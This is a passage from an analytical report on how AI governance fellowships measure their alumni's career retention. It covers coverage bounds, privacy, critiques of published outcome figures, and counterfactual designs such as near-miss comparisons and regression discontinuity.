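Nobody knows q, but it is between 0 and 1. If none of the missing people are in the field, R is cp. If all of them are, R is cp + (1 − c). The true rate therefore lies between these two values, provided that the record-keeper correctly classified the people who were found. The distance between the bounds is 1 − c, so it depends only on coverage.

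For an observed rate of 80%, the bounds are:

| Coverage | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 27% | 93% |
| One half | 40% | 90% |
| 65% | 52% | 87% |
| 90% | 72% | 82% |

The first two rows apply to Clay's dataset. Accounting only for incomplete coverage, the share of all alumni in AI safety could be anywhere from 27% to 93%. The 2024 MATS survey, with 46% coverage and an observed rate of 78%, gives bounds of 36% and 90%. Neither result can show that one programme retains more people than another unless the gap is very large.

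These are worst cases, and the extremes, such as every person missing from LinkedIn having left the field, are very unlikely. An assumption can narrow the range. For example, suppose that missing alumni are at least half as likely to be in the field as those Clay found, but no more likely. Then q lies between 40% and 80%, and the true rate lies between 60% and 80% at one-half coverage, or between 53% and 80% at one-third coverage. The assumption sounds plausible, but a reader who thinks that government staff are hard to find could reject it.

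MATS advises readers to treat its 2025 survey results as an upper bound. This assumes that the missing alumni, whose rate is q, have done no better than the respondents. That is probably true of MATS, but the strict upper bound is higher than the observed rate unless the observed rate is 100%.

A published rate can also be a lower bound that isn't labeled as one. BlueDot calculated its 36% by dividing by everyone admitted, so anyone it could not find counted as outside the field. An organizer who divides only by the people found will usually get a much higher rate. Readers can compare the two rates only if they know what share of people each organizer found.

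The better remedy is to draw a random sample of the missing alumni and put real effort into tracing them through personal emails, former supervisors and phone calls. Suppose there are 1,300 alumni and an ordinary search has found half, of whom 80% are in the field. A record-keeper picks 60 of the missing at random and traces 54, of whom 27 are in the field. The best estimate is then about 50% for the missing group and about 65% for all alumni. Allowing for sampling error and the six people who were never traced, the range for all alumni is roughly 56% to 74%. Without the sample, it was 40% to 90%, so perhaps a week's work has cut the range by almost two thirds.

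The sample has to be random. If the record-keeper traces the 60 people who are easiest to reach, they will probably resemble the original 80%, and the effort will be wasted. Random sampling also requires a list of everyone who took part. Clay did not have one, but organizers do, so they are much better placed to do this than an outsider.

### Privacy and consent

A record-keeper may not be entitled to chase people who have chosen not to reply or who keep no public profile. European and British data protection law requires a lawful reason for holding information about an identifiable person, even if the information is already public. Lawful reasons include consent and a "legitimate interest", which an organisation may rely on after weighing its purpose against the interests of the people concerned. An organisation that gets the data from a source other than the person concerned generally has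 to tell that person.

Thomas-Walters applies this to application files. Programmes collected them to choose fellows, and studying careers is a different purpose, so a programme needs either fresh consent or a documented assessment of its legitimate interests. Thomas-Walters also recommends replacing names with codes, reporting no individual results, and adding a consent checkbox to future application forms. The checkbox takes almost no effort to add, and getting consent from rejected applicants several years later is much harder.

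Asking for consent, however, reduces coverage. Alumni who have left the field, or who regret the fellowship, may be the most likely to refuse, so a database of volunteers only has the same weakness as a voluntary survey. Kairos, an organisation that runs AI safety programmes, is building a shared database called Talent Commons on a "consent-first" basis. It could spare alumni from answering the same questions for every programme they attended. To calculate a rate from it, a researcher would also need to know how many people declined to join.

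European law gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions, and a record of which party's legislators an alumnus has worked for may well qualify. Congressional payroll records are public in the United States, but a European organizer should still get legal advice before copying them into a spreadsheet.

Leaving out names does not always protect people in small groups. The MATS survey had four respondents from one part of its fifth cohort, and its table shows that 100% of them received funding after the programme. Anyone who knows that a particular person in that group responded therefore knows their answer. Organizers often withhold results for groups smaller than five or ten, or combine cohorts to make larger groups. IAPS's first cohort had only twelve people, so readers could easily use its public biographies to identify people in an anonymous table of their destinations.

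LinkedIn can report on alumni without handing over individual records. Upwardly Global, a nonprofit that helps immigrant professionals find work in the United States, joined a LinkedIn pilot that matched more than 8,400 of its alumni and returned only aggregate results. From these it estimated that 35,000 alumni had found jobs over 25 years, almost three times the 12,242 it knew of from direct contact. The estimate relies on a pattern from the past five years holding for the whole period, and on alumni with profiles being typical. Upwardly Global's stated margin of error, below 4%, probably covers only sampling error. A single AI governance fellowship is too small to use this method, but several could pool their alumni.

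Clay shared the dataset case by case. People had to message Clay or fill in a form, and those without a connection to a major AI safety organisation had to explain what they wanted the data for. Each profile was already public, but a list of hundreds of them, with a judgement about whether each person is still in the field, is more useful to recruiters and to anyone who wants to harass or discredit the people on it. Restricting access makes the 80% figure harder for outsiders to check, and critics of the programmes are less likely than supporters to have a connection to a major AI safety organisation.

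An organizer could have its results checked without publishing names by giving an independent researcher the full list under a confidentiality agreement. The researcher would recode a random sample, and the organizer would publish how often the two sets of codes agreed. The public version would give counts by cohort, destination and year, with the coverage beside them, and would name only alumni who had agreed to it. Each named entry would carry a date and a way to ask for removal. Senior officials are an exception, because the public has a legitimate interest in where they worked before and whom they work for next, whether or not they agree to be listed.

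## What organizers' outcome reports say and leave out

Organizers publish much less than an independent checker would want. GovAI gives one percentage and some examples of employers. Horizon gives undated percentages at or near 100, and ERA gives a list of names without a rate. IAPS described what every member of its first cohort did next, but that cohort had only twelve people.

### GovAI

GovAI reports that 60% of alumni had a longer-term AI governance role one year after the fellowship. This figure is the easiest to interpret because it has a fixed time point. Most of the other alumni were in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields. Having a longer-term role by then is a fairly demanding test because a research fellowship doesn't come with a job at the end, so alumni had to find an employer in the field who wanted them for more than a short contract.

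GovAI does not say how many people the 60% is based on, but its annual reports allow a rough estimate. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) reports 36 fellows in 2024, a 50% increase on the year before, which implies 24 in 2023. Since the 60% leaves out the 2025 fellows, it probably covers the 60 fellows from 2023 and 2024 and a smaller number from earlier years.

Because the group is so small, the rate depends a lot on what GovAI means by "longer-term". GovAI also employs visiting researchers, called research scholars, for one year at a time, and had 14 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. A fellow who became a scholar soon after the fellowship could still hold that role at the one-year mark, and GovAI could fairly count it as longer-term or temporary. If five of the 60 were in this position, the choice would change the rate by about eight percentage points.

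GovAI also does not report the share of alumni it could not find. If it had lost track of a fifth of them and calculated the 60% from the rest, the bounds from the previous section would put the true rate between 48% and 68%. That range is much narrower than the one for Clay's dataset, and GovAI could narrow it further by publishing one more number.

GovAI gives two totals for its 2025 fellows, 74 and 81, and 81 is the safer denominator. GovAI describes its growth from 2024 as 125%, which matches a total of 81, while 74 would be a 106% increase. It also describes its plan for about 100 fellows in 2026 as "nearly 25%" growth, which is true only if the 2025 total is 81.

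GovAI names some of the employers its newest alumni have joined. The table compares the examples from its last two reports, grouped by GovAI's own sectors.

| Sector | Employers of 2024 fellows | Employers of 2025 fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Government | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; EU AI Office; US Department of Commerce | UK AI Security Institute |
| Think tanks | RAND; Future of Life Institute; French Center for AI Safety | Foundation for American Innovation; Institute for Law and AI; Safe AI Forum |
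| Industry | Google DeepMind; Frontier Model Forum | Google DeepMind; Anthropic; Frontier Model Forum |

GovAI picked a few examples each year, so the top row doesn't show whether fewer fellows went into government in 2025. An entry like "Google DeepMind" might mean one person or six. The 2025 fellows in Washington had also only started in October, so they had barely finished when GovAI wrote the report.

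The director's introduction to the 2025 report also lists the US Senate as a destination for alumni of GovAI's programmes in general. GovAI doesn't specify whether this means jobs on the Senate's payroll or placement fellowships that a nonprofit pays for, so readers can't tell from this whether the Senate is hiring AI specialists with its own money.

One of the think tanks, the Safe AI Forum, runs international dialogues on AI safety. GovAI alumni founded it, according to an advertisement for a new GovAI post that will pay people to start organisations. So at least one 2025 fellow found a job at an organisation set up by earlier alumni. That's normal in a young field, but it is weaker evidence of outside demand for fellows than a job in a ministry would be. The advertisement also mentions Trajectory Labs, another organisation founded by alumni, which builds safety tests and training environments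 for leading AI developers. Someone coding career outcomes could reasonably put its founders under AI safety or treat them as suppliers to the AI industry.

GovAI has better data than it publishes. Its 2024 report had no retention rate, only a survey in which alumni estimated how much the fellowship had helped them. During 2025 it built its first comprehensive database of what alumni did after its programmes, and it plans to use this for outreach, selection and career support. The 60% figure may well come from this database. If so, GovAI could also report how many alumni work in each sector and how many it has no information about, with almost no extra work.

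The next annual report could be much more informative. The first Washington fellowship, in autumn 2025, had 13 participants (GovAI, 2026), who will reach the one-year mark around the end of this year. The 2025 London fellows have already reached it. A one-year rate published in early 2027, counting only fellows who have reached that mark, could therefore cover roughly 140 people from three years, more than twice as many as before. The 17 Washington fellows of summer 2026 could not be included until late 2027. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes their projects, but it was published in October, less than two months after they finished, which was too early for an outcome report to mean much.

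GovAI's part-time US policy programme could inflate the reported share of its alumni who work in the field. The programme is for people who already work in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. Three cohorts have graduated, and nearly all of the graduates were in policy before they applied. If GovAI added 60 of them, all still in policy, to 60 fellows of whom 36 are in the field, the combined rate would rise from 60% to 80% without anyone changing career. GovAI has given no sign of planning this, but its reports often refer to "alumni of our programs" without distinguishing between programmes, so it's worth checking which ones a figure covers.

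### Horizon

The earliest figure for Horizon comes from *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. It reports that 100% of the fellows who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy and public service roles. The recommendation is undated, but it links to the 2023 *Chronicle* article and refers to Antony Blinken as Secretary of State, which places it between 2023 and January 2025. In July 2026, in the call that Binghamton University reproduced, Horizon put the share of alumni who had moved into full-time roles in policy and government at "over 90%". The two figures don't necessarily show a decline, because only the second specifies full-time roles.

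Horizon's July 2025 call, as PCDN copied it, puts more than 90% of alumni in full-time policy and government roles. Further down, it adds graduate programmes and gives a figure of 100% for the same alumni. Its examples for the 100% include the Pardee RAND Graduate School, which trains policy analysts.

The two numbers probably differ by only a handful of people. In July 2025, Horizon said it had "dozens" of alumni. If there were 50, "more than 90%" would mean that at most four were in graduate programmes rather than full-time policy or government work.

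A year later, the sentence giving the 90% figure is almost unchanged, and the one giving the 100% figure is gone. Perhaps someone took a job outside policy, or an editor thought one figure was enough. Horizon softened its claim of a 100% placement rate at the same time. Any programme that keeps growing will eventually lose a perfect record, so the change means little, though a claim of 100% should have made readers ask what counted as a placement.

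The more serious problem is that none of these figures is tied to a set time after the fellowship. Horizon counts alumni who have "transitioned" to policy roles, so it could indefinitely count someone who spent six months at the State Department and then joined a consultancy. On this reading, the rate describes people's first jobs after the fellowship and cannot fall when they leave policy later. Founders Pledge wrote that fellows had "stayed", which sounds more like retention, but it was writing about people who had finished recently. Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows by then, and many were presumably still in their placements, which can last two years.

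Horizon also groups several kinds of work under "policy and government" without showing how many alumni are civil servants, how many work at think tanks, or whether a job on a technology company's government-affairs team would count. The fellowship covers biotechnology as well as AI, and none of the published percentages shows how many alumni work on AI in government. One employer Horizon cites in both calls is the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Congress created that commission for a limited time, so its staff will have to find other jobs whether or not they want to stay in government.

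Founders Pledge counted only fellows who had completed the programme. The denominator would exclude both a fellow who left a placement halfway through to join an AI company and one whose host office hired them early, so it is not obvious which way this biases the rate. Horizon does not explain how it treats either case.

Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, along with other people in US policy, and all of them thought well of Horizon's ability to secure good placements. All the fellows planned to continue in public service. But people whose salaries Horizon is paying, or recently paid, are likely to speak well of it, and fellows can easily say they plan to stay and later leave. Founders Pledge said it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. It still called Horizon one of the best bets in the area, mostly because of its placements, team and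 focus. Those are defensible reasons to donate, but donors who treat the 100% figure as independent evidence of retention are reading more into it than Founders Pledge did.

Future Horizon figures will be harder to compare with these. The class of 2027 will include senior fellows, who typically have at least twelve years of experience. Horizon has also started a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which quickly places people with government or policy experience in executive branch offices. Many of these experienced fellows would be in policy a few years later even without a fellowship. If Horizon pools them with newcomers, it will more easily keep the rate above 90%.

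Horizon could avoid this by reporting each level separately, which would also make graduate school easier to classify. Junior fellows have typically worked for less than three years, have no doctorate, and can take placements only at think tanks. A law degree or a master's may be the obvious next step for them towards a policy career. A fellow who arrived with a doctorate and spent a year in a Senate office probably has a different reason for taking another degree.

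### ERA, Talos and Pivotal

ERA publishes selected success stories. Its outcomes page has a list of 27 alumni, twelve testimonials and one longer profile, but gives no rate for any outcome. The list includes only people working on risks from the most advanced AI, so it would exclude an alumnus who went to work on transport policy or left research altogether.

ERA began with an eight-week summer fellowship for junior researchers interested in existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, of which AI is only one. Some of its 200 or more past fellows may never have intended to work on AI. They belong in a count of everyone ERA has supported, but including them in an AI governance retention rate would make ERA look worse than it is. To avoid this, ERA would have to report its governance fellows separately from these fellows and from its technical fellows.

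In its first account of what past fellows were doing, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, ERA said it was not trying to prove the fellowship's impact. It was conducting a separate in-house evaluation, which it might publish. The caveat about impact applies equally to the current list.

The list is still somewhat useful because ERA gives an employer for each person. By employer, 19 of the 27 are at think tanks and other nonprofits, four at government AI institutes, two at universities or university institutes, and two at companies. Two of the 19 are debatable, since one works for a magazine and another for an organisation that tests AI models both commercially and for research. Four of the 19 are listed at GovAI, including the person who has since moved to Microsoft. None of the 27 is listed at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but ERA chose which alumni to show, and others may well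 work there.

Clay gives no separate retention rates for Talos and Pivotal, only counts of earlier and later fellowships. Its finding that 80% of people still work in AI safety covers all nine programmes together.

Anyone reporting a retention rate for Talos needs to specify the track. Suppose 25 of 50 participants get a placement and 20 of those 25 are in policy a year later, compared with 10 of the 25 who only did the training. Talos could truthfully report 80% for placement fellows or 60% for everyone. The difference between the tracks would not measure the effect of placements, because Talos chose the stronger participants for them. Donors who read an appeal based on alumni careers, as Talos's was, should ask which participants it covers.

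Pivotal's outcomes are harder to interpret because its cohorts mix governance and technical fellows. Each cohort has about 25 people, so an outcome rate for governance fellows alone might be based on a dozen people, and a single resignation would change it by about eight percentage points. Pivotal would do better to combine several cohorts and report the two kinds of fellow separately.

### The programmes side by side

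The table collects the figures, with Clay's counts of later fellowships standing in for Talos and Pivotal.

| Programme and source | Who is counted | When | What counts | Rate | Breakdown by sector | Share unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, GovAI | Fellowship alumni at least a year out, perhaps 60 or more | One year after the fellowship | Longer-term AI governance role | About 60% | Examples of employers only | No figure |
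| Horizon, Founders Pledge | Fellows who had completed the programme | No fixed time, before 2025 | Policy or public service role | 100% | None | No figure |
| Horizon, PCDN | "Dozens" of alumni | No fixed time, July 2025 | Full-time policy or government role | Over 90% | Examples only | No figure |
| Horizon, PCDN | The same alumni | No fixed time, July 2025 | As above, or a graduate programme | 100% | Examples only | None, if literally true |
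| Horizon, Binghamton University | All alumni | No fixed time, July 2026 | Full-time policy or government role | Over 90% | Examples only | No figure |
| ERA, ERA | 27 chosen alumni out of more than 200 | When ERA last updated the list | Work on risks from the most advanced AI | No rate | Readers can derive it for the 27 | Everyone not on the list |
| IAPS, IAPS | All 12 fellows of 2024 | Within months of the fellowship | Depends on the reader | 33% to 100% | Readers can derive it | 1 of 12 |
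| Talos, Clay | 62 LinkedIn profiles | Any time | A later fellowship | 19% | None | No figure |
| Pivotal, Clay | 67 LinkedIn profiles | Any time | A later fellowship | 15% | None | No figure |
| Nine programmes, Clay | 647 LinkedIn profiles, some of current participants | Any time | Work in AI safety, judged by eye | About 80% | Mostly nonprofits, and 4.5% in non-safety jobs at leading AI companies | Half to two thirds of alumni |

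Horizon reports a much higher retention rate than GovAI, but the published rates would differ even if the two sets of alumni had identical careers. Horizon counts policy jobs on any subject, while GovAI counts only jobs in AI governance. GovAI also excludes temporary roles and checks at a fixed time, when some alumni will already have left their first job. Horizon could still be much better at retaining people, since its fellows leave with a year or more of policy experience and a host office that knows them.

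Some of this difference can be corrected for. If GovAI used the definition behind Horizon's 100%, it would also count alumni who are in graduate programmes, work full-time in policy on another subject, or have held a policy job and left it. GovAI lists graduate education first when describing where the remaining 40% are, so its rate by this definition might be 80% or higher, though alumni in other fields would keep it below 100%. Without the numbers in each group, nobody outside GovAI can work out how much of the gap between the two programmes would remain.

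### How GovAI's 60% fits with Clay's 80%

Clay's 80% and GovAI's 60% can both be right about the same people. Take 100 GovAI alumni a year after the fellowship, of whom 60 have a longer-term AI governance role. Suppose, for illustration, that the other 40 include seven graduate students researching AI policy or safety, eight people in temporary roles at AI policy organisations and five people doing technical safety research. Clay would probably have counted these 20 as working in AI safety too, which would bring the rate to 80%.

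Clay would almost certainly count a long-term job in AI governance as AI safety work. So if GovAI's 60% is accurate, the rate for the same alumni at the same time under Clay's definition would be between 60% and 100%. Clay's 80% is within that range.

The two figures cover different groups of people. GovAI contributed only 118 of Clay's 647 profiles, and some of the 647 were still on a fellowship. If Clay included 100 current fellows and counted them all as being in the field, removing them would lower the 80% to about 76%. Including recent finishers and leaving out alumni who aren't on LinkedIn probably raises Clay's figure further.

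The mix of programmes also matters, but its effect is unknown. Testing whether governance fellows give up more often than technical fellows would require one-year rates for both groups, calculated with the same rule for temporary jobs.

### Government, think tanks, companies and academia

Only the IAPS and ERA lists allow a count of people by destination, using the categories set out earlier. The ERA column uses the employers in ERA's list, so the person who moved to Microsoft is still counted under GovAI.

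| Destination | All 12 IAPS fellows of 2024 | 27 alumni chosen by ERA |
|---|---|---|
| Think tank or nonprofit | 6 | 19 |
| Government | 1 | 4 |
| Intergovernmental body | 1 | 0 |
| Company | 1 | 2 |
| Academia | 1 | 2 |
| Another fellowship | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown | 1 | 0 |

Think tanks and other nonprofits employ the most alumni in both columns, and Clay found the same among the profiles of people still in the field. Despite the weaknesses of each source, the pattern is probably real for research fellowships, because they train people to write policy research and most organisations that hire for that skill are nonprofits. Many of these nonprofits also have close ties to the fellowships. Besides the four alumni at GovAI, ERA's list has one at IAPS and one at Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker whose predecessor ran the programme that became Horizon.

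Far fewer research fellows go into government than a reader of recruitment pages would expect. One in twelve IAPS fellows went there directly. All four ERA alumni in government work at the British or American AI safety institutes, which study AI, rather than in an ordinary ministry or on a legislator's staff. GovAI gives more varied examples, including a British ministry, the US Department of Commerce and the EU AI Office, but no numbers. The true share in government may be higher than in these lists, because civil servants are harder to find. Horizon almost certainly has the largest proportion of alumni in government, given where it places people, but it reports them together with alumni at think tanks.

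The figures on companies are the least satisfactory. Clay's 4.5% would be about 29 people at leading AI companies. It excludes safety teams and does not separate lobbyists and policy staff from engineers. GovAI has named Google DeepMind as an employer of its newest alumni two years in a row. A watchdog would first ask how many alumni hold company policy roles, but nobody can calculate that for any of these programmes from the published record.

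Academia is easy to undercount because organizers treat it as an intermediate stage. Universities don't appear among the employers in GovAI's last two reports, but its recruitment page *Summer Fellowship 2025* mentions Oxford and Cambridge as places where alumni have gone. Doctoral students' recorded outcomes may also change the most over time. A fellow who starts a four-year doctorate in the autumn after the fellowship would be missing from GovAI's longer-term roles at one year and probably at three, and might be drafting AI rules in a ministry at five. GovAI can report these later outcomes if it keeps its database up to date, but a programme that checks only once, a year after the fellowship, will record these people as having left the field.

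## Estimating what the fellowship changed in a career

Even if GovAI traced all its alumni and confirmed that 60% had a longer-term AI governance role after a year, it would not know how many of them owed the role to the fellowship, because it chose them partly for qualities that help people get such roles. In 2025 GovAI received 18,000 applications and took 81 fellows, or one for every 222 applications. The number of applicants is smaller, since some people apply to more than one cohort. But if only one application in twenty came from someone who would have gone into AI governance anyway, there would be 900 such applications, about eleven for each place. A committee that selects for commitment and relevant experience will pick mostly from that group.

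Medical research has good enough records to show how much selection can contribute to the gap between fellows and other applicants. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2023) covers people who applied for a postdoctoral fellowship from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1996 and 2008. Of the winners, 19.2% later won one of the NIH's main grants for independent researchers, compared with 8.8% of the other applicants, a gap of 10.4 percentage points. Comparing winners only with unsuccessful applicants who had similar review scores and backgrounds gave an estimated effect of 2.6 to 4.6 points. More than half of the raw gap probably reflects differences that existed before the awards.

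### Defining the effect

Let F be the share of fellows who work in the field at a stated time after the fellowship. Let C be the share of those same people who would have been working in it at that time if they had not done the fellowship. The effect is

E = F − C

The fellowship's effect is the retention rate minus the counterfactual rate, which is the share of alumni who would have reached a longer-term role anyway. The published retention rate for GovAI alumni is 60%. If 50 of every 100 would have reached such a role without the fellowship, its effect is 10 percentage points. If only 20 would have, the effect is 40 points.

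An organizer can get a high retention rate by admitting people who are already on their way into the field, but this also raises the counterfactual rate, C. A programme for engineers and lawyers with no contacts in AI policy might have a retention rate of 50% and a C of 15%, while a more conservative programme might have 85% and 75%. The conservative programme would look better in publicity, but the first would have changed more than three times as many careers for the same number of fellows.

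The effect also depends on when it is measured. If fellows find jobs within six months and would otherwise have taken eighteen, the effect is large after one year and zero after two. Starting sooner can still be valuable. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, describes its main aim as getting talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, many of whom might have arrived later. A programme with this aim should measure how long people take to find a first job in the field, or at least check at two points in time.

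E counts people without accounting for who would otherwise have filled their jobs. If a think tank hires a former fellow instead of someone equally good, the fellow's career has changed but the field has gained nobody.

AI programmes have barely tried to estimate what their fellowships changed in alumni's careers. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. GovAI was not one of the 17, but its latest annual report has no comparison group either.

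### Asking alumni

The cheapest method is to ask alumni where they would be without the fellowship. This assumes that they can answer accurately and won't exaggerate the effect of a programme that paid them and whose staff may still write their references.

Funders of AI safety work have run two large surveys of this kind, both now fairly old. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy asked 217 people, most of them working to protect humanity's long-term future, what had helped them get there. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, reports that organisations received 60–70% of the credit when respondents divided it among organisations, writings and discussion groups. When respondents could also credit conversations with particular people, organisations received about 40% and those people about 30%. The two measures used different questions, so the extra option may not explain the whole drop, but a fellowship's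 apparent influence can depend heavily on what else respondents can credit. Rose also warns that the data are mainly about successes, since the funder invited people it expected to do well, few of whom had given up.

The funder ran a similar survey of 329 people in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by one of its grant-makers, reports that 60% of them named a programme or organisation that the team was funding among the four biggest influences on their careers. Respondents wrote their own lists, so the survey did not prompt them with names. University groups were the most common answer, named by 25%. Only six people named MATS, and no AI governance fellowship appears among the common answers, which is unsurprising given how small those fellowships were at the time. Naming a programme as a major influence also doesn't mean that the person would have had a different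 career without it. One former GovAI fellow quoted in the post says they "probably would've eventually found [their] way into AI governance work regardless" but credits the fellowship with making this happen much faster.

Other answers are harder to interpret. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but MATS pooled the two answers, and "possibly" may mean very little. A 2025 fellow quoted by ERA credits the programme with "a big counterfactual impact" on a research project and the plan for getting companies to read it, rather than on a career. All the Horizon fellows whom Founders Pledge interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, which is encouraging but consistent with almost any value of C.

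An organizer could get better answers by asking earlier. They could send finalists a short form after the committee has decided but before anyone hears the result, asking what they will do if they don't get a place and whether they have another offer. Gratitude and hindsight can't affect these answers. The organizer can later compare the rejected finalists' predictions with what they did, and use the errors to adjust the fellows' predictions.

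### Asking employers

Employers can say who would otherwise have got the job, which alumni can't. An organizer could write to each hiring manager soon after an alumnus starts and ask who else was on the final list and what the office would have done if this person had not applied. The hire matters much more to the field if the office would have left the post empty than if it would have hired an equally good runner-up. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, has come closest to this, reporting 15 placements from its headhunting in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired.

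The method assumes that managers remember the process and will admit that they had a good alternative, which becomes less likely once they have worked with the new colleague for a year. Managers also see only the people who applied, so they can say whether the fellowship on a CV made a difference, but not whether the applicant would have heard of the job, or wanted it, without the fellowship.

A fellowship's effect on a career also depends on how it helps. In the 2025 survey by MATS, 32 respondents said the program had increased their research or technical skill, 30 that it had strengthened their résumé, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that it had led to a reference from their mentor. More skill can let a fellow do work that might not otherwise have been done, while a better résumé may only help them beat another good candidate to the same job. The employer still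 benefits from easier screening, which may be worth paying for, but that is different from bringing new people into the field.

### Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants

Near-miss applicants are those the committee narrowly rejected at the last selection stage. If they resemble the fellows, their later careers show roughly what the fellows would have done without the fellowship. An evaluator takes the list of finalists from a past round, looks up what each person was doing at the same interval after the decision, and has someone classify the jobs without knowing who was a fellow. This doesn't require changing how the programme selects people, and most of the information is on public profiles, though the consent rules described earlier still apply.

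*Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness) studies 3,075 medical graduates who applied to an NIH research training programme between 1965 and 1975. It compares those who attended with those who passed the first screening but didn't get a place, adjusting for recorded differences between them. Participants were twice as likely to choose a research career. The effect is large, but the period was unusual. The programme also satisfied doctors' wartime obligation to serve, so some rejected applicants may have gone to military hospitals, whereas rejected GovAI applicants have better alternatives.

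Selection and the effects of rejection can both distort a comparison between fellows and near-misses. The committee presumably preferred the fellows for a reason, and if it was right, part of the gap between the groups would have existed without the fellowship. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a grant competition in which researchers just above the funding threshold went on to accumulate more than twice as much money as those just below it, partly because the losers stopped competing. If rejected fellowship applicants give up on AI governance in the same way, a near-miss comparison will count the harm of rejection as a benefit of the fellowship.

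Rejection may also motivate people, or at least not hold them back. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compares 561 junior scientists who narrowly won NIH grants with 623 who narrowly missed. More of those who missed dropped out, but as a group they were more likely to write highly cited papers over the next ten years. This advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for the dropouts.

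The biggest problem with comparing fellows to near-misses in AI governance is that near-misses often join another fellowship. Programmes recruit from the same pool, and a finalist at GovAI is a strong candidate for IAPS, ERA or Pivotal. Programmes may also help the applicants they reject. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post updated in September 2026, offers templates for rejection letters that point people to other opportunities and ways to build their skills. This is kind and probably useful, but it makes near-misses less informative as a comparison group.

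Suppose a share s of near-misses do another fellowship that works just as well. Their rate of being in the field is then C + sE, while the fellows' rate is C + E, and the gap between the groups is

G = E(1 − s)

If half the near-misses find another place, a true effect of 30 points appears as a gap of 15. Dropping those people from the data would overstate the effect, because they are probably the strongest and most determined of the near-misses. It is safer to keep everyone in the group the original decision put them in, report the share who found another place (s) beside the gap, and divide the gap by (1 − s) only as a rough correction.

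An organizer deciding whether to run one programme again next year should use G without the correction, because the other programmes will still be there to accept its rejected finalists, but a funder deciding how much to spend on fellowships overall needs E.

In science too, applicants who miss the NIH postdoctoral fellowship often get a salary from a mentor's grant, win money from a foundation or apply again, as Heggeness and colleagues point out. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, applicants who narrowly missed an NIH grant received $0.29 million less per person from the NIH over the first five years than those who narrowly won one, but the difference disappeared over the next five. Such studies estimate the value of one award over the next best option, which is smaller than the value of having support rather than none.

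### How many people a comparison needs

Even a perfect near-miss group is too small in most programmes. Imagine 40 fellows, of whom 24 (60%) are in the field a year later, and 40 near-misses, of whom 16 (40%) are. The gap is 20 points. With n people in each group, and M standing for the near-misses' rate, the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √( F(1 − F)/n + M(1 − M)/n )

Here both products are 0.24, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.006 + 0.006), or about 21 points, and the interval runs from about −1 to 41. The results are consistent with a programme that changed nobody's career and with one that put two fifths of its fellows into the field. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that a programme has no effect, because the study may have been too small to detect one.

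Halving the margin takes four times as many people, as this table shows for the same rates of 60% and 40%.

| People in each group | Margin of error | Interval around a 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 points | −10 to 50 |
| 40 | 21 points | −1 to 41 |
| 81 (GovAI's 2025 intake) | 15 points | 5 to 35 |
| 160 (four cohorts of 40) | 11 points | 9 to 31 |
| 184 | 10 points | 10 to 30 |
| 738 | 5 points | 15 to 25 |

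A programme with 40 fellows a year would need between four and five cohorts to reach the 184 fellows required for a margin of 10 points. By then, the programme and the job market would probably have changed a good deal. Several programmes could reach 184 fellows in a single year by pooling their results, but this would show only the average effect of a fellowship, not which programme was best. They would need a common definition of the field and should compare each programme's fellows only with its own near-misses before averaging, since GovAI's near-misses may be stronger than some other programme's fellows. A shared list would also show which near-misses had gone to another programme in the pool.

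Adding more near-misses helps only a little. With 40 fellows and 160 near-misses, the margin of error falls from 21 points to 17, and even with unlimited near-misses it would still be 15. The added near-misses would also come from further down the ranking and resemble the fellows less.

These margins account only for chance, not for people the evaluator can't trace. Suppose the evaluator found all 40 fellows but only 28 of the 40 near-misses, and 16 of those 28 were in the field. The near-misses' rate would be 57%, and the gap would shrink to 3 points. If the other 12 had all left the field, the gap would be the original 20 points. If they had all stayed, near-misses would be 10 points ahead. Organizers know their alumni but have mostly lost touch with the people they rejected, so they should spend more effort on tracing the near-misses.

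### Comparing people just above and below a selection score

A more careful version of the near-miss design, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, uses the scores that programmes give applicants. If a programme admits everyone above a cutoff, people just above and just below it should be almost identical, apart from the offer. The evaluator plots the share of applicants working in the field against their scores, fits a curve on each side of the cutoff, and measures the jump between the curves at the cutoff. The method assumes that nobody can adjust a particular applicant's score to move them across the cutoff, and that nothing else changes at that score.

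Dobbie and Fryer (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, used a regression discontinuity design to study Teach For America, a nonprofit that recruits graduates to teach for two years in low-income areas of the United States. In 2007 the organisation began to combine its interview ratings into a single score. Interviewers gave their ratings months before anyone knew how many places there would be, so they could not adjust them to put an applicant above the cutoff. There was no official cutoff, so the researchers located it by testing which score best separated the people who got offers from those who didn't.

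Staff reviewed borderline applicants again, and about a fifth of the people who got offers turned them down, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of serving by 36 percentage points. To estimate the effect of serving, Dobbie and Fryer divided the jump in each outcome at the cutoff by the jump in service. A year after their two-year service ended, people who had served were 36.5 percentage points more likely to work in a school, and 43.3 points more likely to work in education generally, than if they had not served.

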